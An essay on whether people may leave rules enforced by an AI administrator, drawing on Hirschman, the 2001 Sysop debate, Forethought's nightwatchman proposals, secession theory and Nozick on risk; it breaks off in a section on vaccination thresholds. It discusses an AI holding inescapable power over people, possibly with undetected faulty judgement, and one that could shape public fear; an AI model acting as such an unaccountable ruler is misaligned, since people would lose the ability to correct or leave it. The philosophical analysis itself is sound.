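# Exit rights under AI-administered rules and their limits

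## What leaving AI-administered rules means

An exit right is a right to leave a set of rules by moving away, withdrawing from an agreement or rejecting the authority behind the rules. Citizens have such rights against many states, members have them against clubs and churches, and states have them under many treaties. This report covers exit from rules that an AI system applies and enforces. "Administrator" means that system and any human bodies that direct it, and "departing party" means the person, group or state that wants to leave.

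Leaving AI-administered rules can mean opting out, leaving a jurisdiction, or seceding. Someone who opts out stays under the rules but is exempt from one rule or one kind of decision. For example, a taxpayer who asks for a human official instead of an automated assessment still owes tax under the same law as everybody else. Someone who emigrates or closes an account with an online service leaves a jurisdiction, meaning everything that one authority decides in one place, and usually enters another. A group secedes when it leaves and takes territory or resources with it in order to govern itself.

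A party cannot leave an order that covers everyone by crossing a border. It can leave only if the administrator releases it from the rules where it is, or if it finds a place the order does not reach. The order's builders may have made sure that no such place exists.

### Exit, voice and the value of leaving

The usual vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* dealt with what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and complain, vote, organise or protest (voice). Exit is usually easier for the person who uses it, but it conveys little information. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections*, Hirschman (1980) contrasted the detail in a complaint with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit", and pointed out that exit can go unnoticed altogether. If unhappy customers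 circulate among several equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones.

Hirschman thought voice mattered most where the provider does not yet know how to do the job. His example was day care for small children, where demand had grown faster than anyone's knowledge of how to provide it well. An AI administrator seems to be this kind of provider, at least in its early years. A designer who lets people leave but gives them no way to complain will learn very little about why they left.

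Hirschman also associated voice with public hazards. In his account, customers stop buying a food that tastes worse, but they protest about one that endangers health, partly because working for a public cause can feel rewarding, while complaining is normally a chore. A simpler reason is that nobody can get away from a danger that reaches everywhere.

Exit is valuable mostly because people lack a voice where they need it most. In Cato Unbound's *Why Digital Exit Rights Are Not Enough* (2020), the legal scholar Ilya Somin lists refugees from ethnic and religious oppression, women escaping patriarchal societies and Uighurs fleeing detention camps. About a third of the world's population lives under authoritarian regimes, and Somin argues that emigration is probably the only political choice they will ever have. In *Voting with Your Feet* (2011), the political theorist Mark Warren argues more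 generally that exit can give people power effectively and with little effort, particularly people who have no voice, although democratic theorists tend to treat it as something for markets. The argument applies to AI administrators with little adjustment, because someone whom an automated system governs badly may have no vote over it and nobody to petition.

Exit also protects people who stay. Hirschman writes in *Exit, Voice, and the State* that eighteenth-century observers such as Montesquieu and Adam Smith welcomed it as a restraint on arbitrary rule and taxation. More wealth had become movable, so a ruler who treated its owners too harshly could lose both them and their wealth. A weakness of this check is that it depended on people rich enough to leave. Hirschman also notes that in a number of aboriginal societies, exit was widely available and there was no state. If anyone can leave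 any rule at any moment without losing anything, it is hard to say that the rule binds them.

The remaining argument is that exit helps people learn. Nobody knows in advance which ways of living together will turn out well, and those who leave to try one produce evidence for everyone else. Adam Thierer, a policy writer, defends sanctuary cities in Cato Unbound's *Giving Meaning to Voice and Exit* (2020) as a way to encourage "experiments in alternative governance models" and to let people live as they choose. This argument depends more heavily than the other two on the assumption that a failed experiment mostly hurts the people who try it, as when a commune collapses and ruins its members but not its neighbors.

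### What exists and what people have only proposed

In some places, officials already routinely leave decisions to machines. Since 2017, Germany's Fiscal Code has let tax offices issue fully automated assessments unless something about the case calls for an official. Taxpayers can have an official involved by filling in a free-text field on the return. Much of this automation is ordinary rule-following software with little that anyone would call AI, but the people subject to its decisions are in much the same position as they would be with AI.

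Platform moderation operates on a far larger scale. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects them. Over a six-month window in 2026, it held about 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms, which reported 43% of the decisions, some 1.6 billion, as fully automated. Product listings on shopping services make up most of the volume, but some of those decisions remove people's speech or their livelihoods. People can leave all of these systems. A seller can move to another marketplace, at a cost, and an emigrant eventually stops filing German tax returns.

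An AI that enforces limits on everyone, everywhere, exists only on paper. One current design is Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI, which would stay more powerful than anything else in the colony that the probe founded. It would let the colonists govern themselves as they wished, apart from a short list of prohibitions such as seizing others' property, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It would also stop any further probe that did not carry a copy of it. May colonists set off into the unknown and govern themselves entirely? Forethought's answer is no. (A related proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, would put a single such AI in charge of keeping the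 peace on Earth.)

### The Sysop exchange of March 2001

The idea that a colony ship should carry its own enforcer is at least twenty-five years old, and so is the argument about whether anyone could escape that enforcer. In March 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was posting on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would radically extend human life and abilities. He was defending a scenario in which a benevolent superintelligence served as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. He called it the Sysop, short for system operator. People would own their share of matter and do what they liked with it, but any attempt to use it to violate someone else's rights would fail, the way a forbidden command on a computer returns an error.

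In a message titled *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Worley (2001) objected that the Sysop would veto what people did with computing matter they had made with their own machines. Worley saw a choice between living free at the risk of destruction and living "inside a cage" in near-perfect safety, and preferred the risk. Worley treats that risk as one each person takes on for themselves, and does not discuss what happens to their neighbours.

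Justin Corwin then asked why a person who disliked the arrangement could not just leave the Sysop's space. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, replied by asking what the starship would be made of. It would presumably be matter from the solar system, and "All the matter here is SysopMatter". Anything the traveller built at Alpha Centauri would also be Sysop matter, because tools made of Sysop matter would produce more of it. Yudkowsky allowed that an unmodified biological body could probably be free of it. On his account, nobody would notice any of this until somebody tried to torture somebody.

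Older writing on exit assumes that going far enough away amounts to leaving, as it does for Montesquieu's merchants and Somin's refugees. The reply breaks this link between distance and exit, because Corwin's traveller could cross four light years and still be under the same administrator.

Yudkowsky had a standing challenge for critics to name one concrete thing that people should be able to do and that a Sysop would not let them do. Jim Fehlinger's answer, in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001), was leaving. He worried that to stay in control, the Sysop would have to out-think any coalition of the people it protected. It would therefore have to keep improving itself for as long as they did, perhaps for ever, and might change in a way that nobody foresaw. He asked whether one person could split off a universe of their own and irrevocably leave the Sysop and everyone else behind, whether two friends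 could do so together, and whether all the clients could unanimously decide to leave the Sysop.

These cases differ in who could be harmed. A person alone in a sealed universe seems to threaten nobody, unless they create others there and harm them. Two friends who leave together can harm each other, and one may regret leaving but be unable to return. If everyone leaves by unanimous vote, no outsider remains to object, but people not yet born had no say, and those who left have given up their protection against one another.

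In a second message, headed *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) addressed the worry about failure. He explained that nobody would program the Sysop to be a Sysop. It would be a Friendly superintelligence, his term for an AI that reliably acts for people's benefit, and it would have concluded that this arrangement served them best. If a catastrophe were big enough to break the arrangement, which he thought totally implausible, the AI would give up the role. Anyone who wished could then leave, Sysop-free, in an "Eganic lifeboat". The name refers to the novelist Greg Egan, in whose *Permutation City* the inhabitants of a simulated world lose it to beings they had not planned for. Torture and child abuse might return as a result, but in this scenario the alternative was extinction.

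That message quotes Fehlinger's three questions at the bottom but leaves them unanswered. The lifeboat does not really cover them, because it is available only once the Sysop has stepped down, and Fehlinger was asking about leaving one that was still in charge. The reply also assumes that the AI's judgement survives whatever goes wrong, so that it can recognise the failure and withdraw. An administrator that had drifted into error without noticing would not launch the lifeboats. According to an August 2001 message, *Re: Stem Cell Debate*, people could still get rid of the Sysop by convincing it that this was the most Friendly thing to do. That would not help if the Sysop's judgement were unsound, which is when people would most want to be rid of it.

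*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the dangers of having many independent communities, each with its own superintelligence. If attack beats defence at the limit of technology, a single aggressor could start a war that no shield would stop. If defence beats attack, the communities are safe from each other, but outsiders could not intervene in a "hell polis" whose rulers create and torture trillions of victims. Strong defences would also not cover everybody while the communities were still being founded. As new AIs keep appearing, an aggressor will turn up sooner or later, which Yudkowsky compared to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades appears. That aggressor would swallow everyone not already protected by an existing superintelligence.

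To put the card argument into numbers, suppose that each new independent AI has a one in a thousand chance of being an aggressor. The chance of at least one aggressor among *n* of them is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% for a thousand AIs and over 99% for five thousand. The one in a thousand figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the odds never improve as people learn. Still, the general conclusion is hard to avoid if departures continue without limit and a single aggressor is enough.

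Yudkowsky accepted that there would be no reason to have a Sysop if someone showed that neither danger was real or that a Sysop would not help. He regarded an objection such as "no one entity can be trusted with power" as a factual claim, and if it were true, a Friendly AI would have to leave humanity with several independent civilisations. He left open whether Earth would become a refuge for people who chose to remain ordinary biological humans. If it did, he expected the Sysop to keep an unobtrusive presence there to make sure that none of them built a hell polis or tried to absorb the others. This would be a partial exit, because the people there would leave most of the rules but remain bound by a few that protect others.

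Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, had contrasted a democracy of power with a world in which people's development depended on overlords granting favours. In December, Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: The Politics of Dancing* that a substantial minority of people apparently could not hear about the Sysop without picturing a tribal chief. He thought of it as closer to a law of physics, which does not decide to meddle with a falling rock. "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked", he wrote. He had given up on explaining it, but nothing in the message suggests that he had come to think the argument wrong. Bradbury's unease does not depend on picturing a chief, however, because an AI can have bugs, unlike a law of physics.

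### The problem

Forethought's later proposal faces much the same difficulty. Forethought also argues that, with enough star systems, one is statistically certain to go rogue, and that punishing it afterward would come too late. It admits that if all the nightwatchmen were identical and shared a bug, every settled system would be in trouble, because no system could overpower its own nightwatchman. Without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only its narrow code, Forethought would probably oppose the idea.

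Allowing exit also carries a danger of catastrophic harm, meaning harm to very many outsiders that nobody can undo or compensate afterwards. The usual case for exit doesn't account for this danger because it assumes that people who leave unwisely bear the consequences themselves. Warren's article starts from the principle that democracy means including those whom a collective decision may affect. People asking to leave a bad administrator's rule can appeal to that principle, but so can everyone within reach of a departing party that might build a weapon no defence can stop.

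An exit right protects people from a bad administrator, but it may also release someone who can harm everybody. These situations will often look alike from outside, because an oppressive administrator has every reason to describe the people trying to leave as dangerous, and dangerous people would want to claim they are oppressed. Whoever designs the right has to write it before knowing whether the people invoking it are dangerous.

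## Whether a group may leave, and when it may be stopped

Political philosophers have several theories of when a group may secede from a state without the state's consent. A right to secede can be a bare permission, which means only that the group does nothing wrong by leaving, or a claim-right, which puts everyone else under a duty not to interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* points out that a group can have the permission without the claim-right, in which case the state might do nothing wrong by stopping it. A bare permission would give a group little protection under an AI administrator, which will usually be strong enough to stop anyone it is permitted to stop.

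A claim-right that held whatever the consequences would be implausible, so the theories below are best read as theories of pro tanto rights, which hold unless a strong enough reason overrides them.

### Three theories of secession

According to remedial-right-only theories, a group may secede only as a last resort against serious and persistent injustice, much as a people may revolt against a tyrant. Allen Buchanan, the most prominent defender of this view, lists three such injustices: large-scale violations of basic human rights such as genocide, unjust annexation, and the persistent violation of agreements that gave the group self-government within the state. He has also considered adding a state's refusal to negotiate about self-government with a group that has a reasonable claim to it. The theory explains how a state can lose its title to territory by no longer providing the justice that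 gave it the title, and it gives states a reason to behave well.

On this view, a group that has suffered no wrong may not secede unilaterally, whether or not it is dangerous. Most people would probably want to stop a dangerous group, but this rule does not depend on the danger. It applies equally to a few hundred people who want to farm without supervision and to people who want to engineer pathogens without supervision. A group that is both wronged and dangerous is a harder case. Under the theory, it has a right to leave unless leaving would cause still greater injustice or devastating harm to more people, for example by starting a serious war.

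Plebiscitary theories, also called choice theories, do not require a group to have suffered injustice before it may secede. Harry Beran defended an early version, and Christopher Wellman's is now the most prominent. Wellman holds that a group has the right to secede if and only if a majority in its part of the territory votes for it, the group is willing and able to run a well-functioning state, and the state it leaves behind can still function. He argues that a state may coerce the people in a territory only because somebody has to protect their rights there. On his view, once the people of a region can do that themselves, the state loses its authority over them.

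Under Wellman's conditions, a dangerous group could leave even if it had suffered no wrong. For example, a well-run country of ten million people might vote nine to one for independence and plan risky research on engineered pathogens. It would have a majority and could govern itself, and the rest of the world would function well without it unless a pathogen escaped from a laboratory.

Under ascriptivist theories, the right to secede belongs only to groups of a certain kind, usually nations, whose members mostly belong without having chosen to. The nineteenth-century nationalist Mazzini thought that every nation should have its own state. Later defenders argue that nations need states to protect their character, or that democracy and redistribution work only among people who see each other as compatriots. Critics usually object that nations live intermingled and claim the same land, so giving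 all of them this right would encourage ethnic violence. David Miller therefore says only that nations have a "strong claim" to a state, which may leave room for weighty considerations on the other side.

In its simple form, the nationalist theory would give a people with a long common history the right to leave even if its government ran a reckless weapons programme. The people most eager to leave an AI-administered order may have nothing in common except a dislike of being governed by machines, in which case the theory would give them no right to leave, however harmless they were.

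### Putting the danger back in

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises all these theories for not taking the risks of secession seriously enough. When Croatia left Yugoslavia in the early 1990s, its declaration of independence did not commit to minority rights. Serbs in Croatia remembered the massacres of the Second World War, and leaders who wanted a Greater Serbia easily mobilised them. Few people who knew the region's history would have expected a peaceful outcome. Norway's departure from Sweden, by contrast, carried little risk and caused no violence. Secession by Scotland or Quebec would probably also carry little risk, and Canada's Supreme Court has outlined how Quebec could negotiate its exit.

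The encyclopedia concludes that the remedial theory gives better answers when the risk is high, and the plebiscitary theory does when the risk is low. It would have been unreasonable, for example, to make the Norwegians prove that Sweden had oppressed them. As the risk grows, a group needs a worse grievance to justify leaving, and even extreme injustice might not be enough if secession were likely to set off a nuclear holocaust.

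This sliding scale is a good starting point for an exit right, but it needs two changes before anyone could use it against an AI administrator. First, only danger that the departing party itself creates, through what it holds or might build, should count against its right to leave. Much of the danger in Croatia came from people who were ready to resist the new state by force. If that kind of danger counts, a government can abolish the right by threatening to fight, and an AI administrator could make every departure high-risk by threatening to bombard any region that leaves.

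The other problem is at the top of the scale, where people suffering the worst injustice would have to stay because their departure is too dangerous. For high-risk cases, the encyclopedia recommends self-government inside the state instead of independence. That is sensible for a group that only wants to run its own affairs. It would not help people whom the administrator is killing, because they would need a different administrator.

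Each theory can take the danger into account, though each faces a different difficulty. The remedial theory is already strict with dangerous groups, but it needs an exception for harmless groups that have no grievance. Miller's version of the nationalist theory has room for danger among the considerations that may defeat a nation's claim, but ascriptivists have not said how to weigh them. Whether a group is a nation also has no obvious bearing on whether it will poison its neighbours, so once the danger is weighed properly, nationhood matters very little to whether the group may leave.

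Wellman could say that a dangerous group has the right to secede but that the need to avoid large-scale violence overrides it. In the encyclopedia, the remedial theorist's answer is that the danger removes the right instead of outweighing it. A claim-right exists only if others have a duty not to interfere, and nobody has a duty to stand by while massive violence approaches. Wellman also seems inconsistent, since he thinks a group unable to run a functioning state has no right to secede, and it is arbitrary to treat a comparable risk to outsiders more leniently.

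Under an order that covers everyone, though, Wellman's theory can be repaired more simply. He requires that the remainder still function after a group leaves. Everybody outside the departing group belongs to that remainder, so the condition already covers every potential victim. It only has to apply to risks as well as certainties. With this change, a departing group would need a vote, competence and safety, but its members would not have to prove that they are victims. The amended theory is probably the best of the three for this purpose.

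Buchanan's latest work on secession adds that whether a group may leave depends partly on whether existing institutions can contain the risks of its leaving. A powerful administrator therefore has to let more groups leave as it gets better at noticing and stopping dangerous acts from a distance.

Whether danger removes a group's right to leave or only overrides it affects what the group may be owed after a refusal. If the right is only overridden, its members have lost something they were entitled to and may be owed something in return. They would seem to be owed nothing if they had no right to leave.

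### Nozick's independents

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), best known for arguing that only a minimal state can be just, offers a middle position. Its fourth chapter, "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk", deals with people who refuse to be governed and might hurt somebody.

Nozick imagines a place without government where people hire private agencies to protect them, until one agency dominates the area. A few people living among its clients refuse to join. These "independents" judge for themselves when someone has wronged them and carry out the punishment themselves. Nozick starts from John Locke's view that nobody may be forced into civil society, so the agency may not simply force them to join. But an independent might punish the wrong person.

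The agency could keep independents off its clients' land, but this would leave holes in its territory and would not stop independents whose devices can strike across the boundary. The agency could also let independents act and penalise them afterwards if they got it wrong, but by then the victim may be dead. An independent with such a device is in much the same position as a departing party that could cause a catastrophe.

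Why forbid anything, if the person who does the damage pays for it? One of Nozick's reasons is deterrence. Someone who does a harmful act has a probability *p* of getting caught, and then pays compensation *C*, goes through the ordeal of a trial *D*, and covers the cost of the search and trial *E*. With probability 1 − *p* they get away with it and enjoy a gain *G*. Compensation is unlikely to deter them if

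*p*(*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*)*G*.

If the chance of getting caught is one in five and getting away with the act is worth 100, the penalty would have to exceed 400 to deter it. For an act that might kill everybody, the chance of getting caught is close to zero in the cases where it does, because nobody would be left to catch those responsible.

Nozick gives more space to fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger says, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises the same $2,000, that person will spend the month afraid. Few people would feel this way about a stranger who might borrow their car and pay for it. Compensating the people whose arms get broken does nothing for the others who were afraid. No single attacker caused the general fear, so it is hard to make any one attacker pay for it. Nozick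 concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in banning such acts. He considers the effects of allowing an act as well as the effects of the act itself. Similarly, a rule that let anyone leave with a dangerous capability might frighten people even if nobody ever used one.

But fear is a weak basis for limiting exit. Nozick wonders whether people who grew up among random attacks would get used to them, and asks in a footnote whether someone who imposes a risk could hand out tranquillisers instead of compensation. An AI administrator that influences what people read could make them more or less afraid of a departing group. People may also fail to fear a danger they do not understand.

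A point Nozick makes in passing provides a better foundation. Some injuries cannot be compensated, so a policy that allows harm only if the victim is compensated cannot cover them. Catastrophic harm is, by definition, this kind of injury.

### Acts that only might do harm

Most departing groups would create only a risk of catastrophe, and almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. Nozick lists three ways to treat a risky act. A society can ban it and punish people who do it even if no harm results. It can also allow the act and make the doer pay either those who are hurt or everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not they are hurt.

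Paying the victims afterwards is useless if the harm is a catastrophe. Paying everyone exposed in advance makes sense in principle, since workers in dangerous jobs already accept higher wages for the risk. But if each of eight billion people wanted one dollar, a departing group would need eight billion dollars, and it would still have paid nothing to people not yet born. The remaining option for serious risks of catastrophe is a ban.

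Nozick does not say how serious the risk must be. One could multiply the probability of a harm by its size and ban whatever exceeds a threshold. He admits that he cannot see a principled way for the natural-rights tradition, in which he works, to set this threshold. In that tradition, even stealing a penny violates someone's rights, so there is no minimum harm from which to derive it.

Risks also add up, as in Yudkowsky's deck of cards, so departures that seem tolerable one at a time may be intolerable together. Nozick thinks that in a state of nature no one is entitled to choose which of many small risks may continue. The risk-takers could agree to divide a limited number of permits, perhaps by lottery, but each would do better by staying out while the others held back.

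An administrator could issue the permits, since it is the central body that Nozick's state of nature lacks. It could also pay some groups to stay. Nozick notes in a later chapter that if the aim is only to keep the total danger below a threshold, those who might be restrained would have some reason to compete on price. The groups that cared least about leaving would presumably accept the lowest payments.

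### What a harmless community would be owed

Nozick gives the example of an epileptic who is banned from driving but might never have hurt anyone. Nobody can tell in advance which epileptics are safe, but Nozick asks why a safe one should bear the full burden of other people's ignorance. His principle of compensation holds that when a ban covers acts that only might harm others, those who gain security from the ban must compensate people for any disadvantage it causes them.

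In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Eric Mack sorts outsiders into three classes on Nozick's behalf. The agency may suppress outlaws and reckless people outright. It must leave alone anyone it knows to be about as careful as itself. It may restrain the people in between, whose methods are moderately risky, if it compensates them.

Nozick would compensate a restrained group for less than it might hope. A manufacturer who has to give up a dangerous process but has other profitable ones receives nothing, because most people manage without their most lucrative option. The epileptic receives the cost of taxis minus what running a car would have cost. Nozick also refuses to pay people for dropping plans they made only to be paid for dropping them, which he compares to blackmail. A group that threatens to leave only to get a better deal for staying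 would therefore be owed nothing.

Suppose 5,000 people ask to leave an AI-administered order with their land and equipment. They are harmless, but the administrator cannot tell. It lets them make their own laws, but it keeps the right to inspect the community and forbids it to have an armed force, certain laboratory equipment and large computing clusters. Mack remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* that Nozick never says what is due to agencies that were reliable all along but could not prove it. This community is in the same position. Still, the principle answers much of that question.

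Whether the bans disadvantage the community is not obvious, but the fairer test is to compare the lives that people can lead under them. Nozick suggests that being disadvantaged may mean being hampered in comparison with others, and if the same bans apply to everybody, nobody seems more hampered than anyone else. But his agency owes independents compensation because it bans private punishment, which they, unlike its clients, were using to protect themselves. Inspections are likewise a small burden on people who are content with the administrator and a large one on people who have arranged their lives around being rid of it.

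The administrator most clearly owes the community protection, because the community may not arm itself. Suppose the community's own defence would have cost $10 million a year and the administrator's protection costs $14 million. The administrator owes the community either the $4 million difference or the protection itself for at most $10 million. If the community would have relied on unpaid volunteers, the ban has not saved it any money, so the administrator must provide the protection and may charge only what the community can spare without hardship.

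The same reasoning applies to the banned equipment. If the community needed it to make medicines, the administrator should supply the medicines for no more than it would cost to make them. If the equipment would only have been the community's most profitable line of business, the administrator owes nothing. The people protected by the inspections should pay for them.

Spread over eight billion beneficiaries, $4 million a year comes to a twentieth of a cent each, so an administrator could hardly claim to be too poor to pay. Nozick argues that even a society that is too poor to pay must share what it has until the people it restrains are no worse off than everyone else.

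Money and services may not compensate people who wanted, above all, not to be watched. Nozick faces this difficulty when he discusses detaining people because they seem likely to commit crimes. He suggests that only a guarded area with resort hotels and recreational facilities might compensate them, and that it would be good enough once other people tried to get in. A restricted community could similarly check whether outsiders apply to join on the same terms. Applications would show that the terms suit the applicants, but not much about whether they compensate members who cared mostly about independence.

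Nozick expected the duty to pay to be a serious check on preventive restraint. The duty would check an AI administrator only if the human bodies directing it, or the people it governs, felt the cost.

### Objections to Nozick's argument

Murray Rothbard, the economist and anarchist whose attack on the state prompted Nozick's project, argued that even a minimal state violates rights because it taxes people and forcibly suppresses competing agencies. Mack thinks the taxation charge fails because Nozick's minimal state is funded by its customers' fees. The suppression charge does apply, and Nozick's main answer is that the agency pays compensation.

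That answer creates two problems for Nozick. Mack explains that the chapter treats rights as if they were protected by a liability rule, under which others may override a right as long as they pay for the loss. Elsewhere in the book, Nozick treats rights as if they were protected by a property rule, under which nobody may override a right without the owner's consent. He even writes that allowing boundary crossings for compensation "embodies the use of persons as means". The same reasoning would also let a government tax people whenever its services were worth as much to them as the money, which would justify a more conventional state than the one he set out to defend.

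This objection seems right for ordinary competition between protection firms, but it is weaker when a departure might kill millions of people. Those people have not consented either, and if nobody may act without the consent of everyone affected, either the group that wants to leave or the outsiders must give way. A community that has to stay can be at least partly compensated, but people who have died cannot.

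Rothbard also pointed out, according to Mack's notes, that no state seems to have arisen from voluntary subscriptions. Nozick was asking whether one could, but anyone judging a real administrator will want to know how it came to power. Mack describes a regime that begins in murder and plunder but whose rulers later become conscientious libertarians, and he thinks its legitimacy should depend mainly on how it behaves now. Buchanan, by contrast, includes unjust annexation in his list of grounds for leaving. By his list, if an AI administrator took over a region against its people's will, they would have a ground for leaving even if it had governed them well ever since.

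Another complaint is that Nozick's treatment of risk has no principle behind it, which he partly concedes. He draws no line between tolerable and intolerable risks, and says he is not completely comfortable using a principle whose details he has not worked out. His first attempt covered only activities that nearly everyone engages in, such as driving. But whether an activity qualifies depends on how it is described, since Russian roulette can be described as having fun, which nearly everyone does. His move to the idea of disadvantage reduces this problem, but he offers no theory of disadvantage.

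His defence is that a principle can start out fuzzy if something like it is correct. That is reasonable in philosophy, but a fuzzy rule gives an administrator discretion. Whoever writes an exit right would have to find the missing threshold elsewhere and define harm. Mack notices that the principle covers acts that "might harm" others, where one would expect acts that might violate their rights. Emigrants harm the people they leave behind when they take their skills and taxes with them. If that kind of harm were enough, an administrator could forbid almost any departure as long as it paid some compensation.

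The agency also judges its own case. It forbids methods that it considers unreliable and generally approves of its own, and because it is the strongest party, its opinion takes effect. Mack finds no political or constitutional check on it in the book, and notes that Nozick seems to assume that its interference frightens nobody. People who know that an AI may refuse to let them leave could be as apprehensive as people who know that a stranger may break their arm.

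Nozick has a rule that would help: if an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition holds, nobody may do it without first making sure, from the best feasible position, that the condition holds. He applies this to people who punish others without good evidence of guilt. Holding people against their will also violates their rights unless letting them go would be dangerous, so an administrator that refused exit without investigating would break the same rule. A group that left with dangerous equipment it had never tested would break it too.

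### Forbidding departure and forbidding what comes after

An administrator that fears what a group will do could forbid it to leave, or let it leave and forbid the dangerous act, such as building a certain weapon. Nozick examines a similar choice in the sixth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, because his argument seemed to permit too much. If an agency may defend itself by forbidding risky punishments, perhaps it may also forbid people to join a rival agency that could one day become a threat.

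By the usual doctrine, country X may strike first if country Y is about to attack, but not merely because Y is growing stronger and might attack later. Nozick shows that this distinction does not rest on a difference in probability, as most people would assume, by comparing two cases with equal probabilities. X may use force if Y is about to spin a roulette wheel that will inflict the damage of a war on X with probability 0.025, but not if Y is only arming and the chance that this ends in an attack is also 0.025.

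The two cases differ because once the wheel is spinning, the harm can follow without any further choice by Y, whereas a country that is arming would still have to choose to attack. Nozick suggests that no one may forbid an act that can lead to harm only if the person who does it later decides to do wrong, except when the act is a planned prelude to that wrong.

Leaving an order is usually like acquiring a weapon. It makes a group better able to do something terrible, but the group would still have to decide to do it, and most groups would not. Under Nozick's principle, an administrator may ban the weapon but may not stop the group from leaving.

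Some departing groups could cause harm without any member making another wrongful decision. A group might take along a laboratory with poor containment, where an accident could happen, or an AI system that could act disastrously on its own. Nozick allows that restraint may be legitimate where people are mere "mechanisms now set into operation", a description that fits a badly controlled AI better than it fits any person. In these cases the administrator could let the people leave but forbid them to take the equipment.

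The hardest objection to the principle is that an administrator that waits may lose its ability to act. Nozick accepts this consequence. If the early steps are harmless in themselves, he says, it is "not absurd" to hold that others may not interfere, even though they will be in a weaker position later. This is tolerable if waiting only makes a later fight harder, but much less so if it means nobody survives. Nozick leaves open whether rights must give way to avert what he calls "catastrophic moral horror".

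A reasonable amendment would let an administrator forbid a departure only where it could not detect and stop the dangerous act afterwards. If a group on Earth would need two years to build a weapon, and inspectors would notice the work and could arrive within a week, a ban on the weapon is enough. A colony at Alpha Centauri is more than four light years away, so news of a weapon would take over four years to reach Earth, and any response would take at least as long to get back. If the colonists could finish the weapon in five years, a ban enforced from Earth could not stop them.

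Forethought's plan to put a nightwatchman on every probe would avoid the need to forbid such journeys, because the enforcer travels with the colonists and can stop the dangerous act on the spot. Colonists who want no enforcer would find this little better than a ban on leaving. If they would never have built the weapon, they have a claim to compensation under Nozick's principle, although it is hard to think what anyone could offer them.

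## Estimating the danger of a departure

If an administrator forbids a departure only when it could not detect and stop the dangerous act afterwards, it still has to estimate how dangerous the departure is. It also has to consider groups together, because small risks add up.

### Judging one departing party

Capability is the obvious thing to assess first, because a group that could never cause a catastrophe needs no further examination. Capability includes what the group would take with it and what it could build later. A group's breakout time is how long it would need to gain a catastrophic capability once nobody restrained it.

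A capability that is fairly hard to acquire can still be intolerable if a single use does enough damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working together for a year. If they can make only one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities might well survive in a world where anybody could do the same. If they can make a pathogen that kills billions when released at a single point, Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few more years.

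Most people who could destroy civilisation would not want to. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few who would do it even if they suffered greatly for it, and thinks that any large population contains some of them. Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. A departing group's declared intentions are weak evidence of how dangerous it is, because a dangerous group would declare the same ones. A release with no end date also covers the group's descendants, whose intentions may differ from those of the people leaving now.

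A community can cause a serious accident without bad intentions. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing, and the fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Since some of the best-funded physicists in the world made this mistake, a small community's assurance that its laboratory is safe deserves some scepticism.

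Whether an event would be a catastrophe depends on how far the harm reaches and whether anyone can undo it. An explosion in a laboratory kills people who chose to work there, but a pathogen from the same laboratory can cross a border. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how a grazier named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied, became the country's most hated pest and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin had neither malice nor advanced technology, but nobody could undo the release.

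The last thing to estimate is what outsiders could do to protect themselves. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening when someone discovers a dangerous technology and closing when an affordable defence arrives. An estimate of danger therefore needs a date, because a group that is too dangerous to release today may be harmless once its neighbours can make a vaccine within days.

For harms that are wide and irreversible enough to count as catastrophic, a rough formula puts the rest together:

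*p* = *c* × (*i* + *a*) × (1 − *d*)

Here *c* is the chance that the group has the capability in a given year, *i* is the chance that it then uses the capability deliberately that year, *a* is the chance that it causes the same harm by accident, and *d* is the chance that defences stop the harm in time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a community leaves with a biological laboratory and has a 1% chance of being able to make a catastrophic pathogen in any year. If it can, the chance of a deliberate release is 0.1% and the chance of an accidental escape is 0.4%, for a total of 0.5%. Outside defences would stop four outbreaks in five. Then *p* is 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.2, or one in 100,000 a year. With a real group, evaluators would know its equipment much better than its intentions.

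 If *c* is ten times too low, so is *p*.

### Why vaccination rules survive exemptions

Some rules keep working when a few people ignore them. Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share *s* of the population is immune, that person infects only R0 × (1 − *s*) others, and outbreaks die out once this figure falls below one. The share that needs to be immune is therefore 1 − 1/R0, the formula given in *Can the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant Confer Natural Immunity against COVID-19?*

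The usual estimates of R0 for measles are 12 to 18. About 92% to 94% of people therefore need to be immune, and roughly 6% to 8% can go unprotected without putting everyone else at risk of a sustained epidemic.

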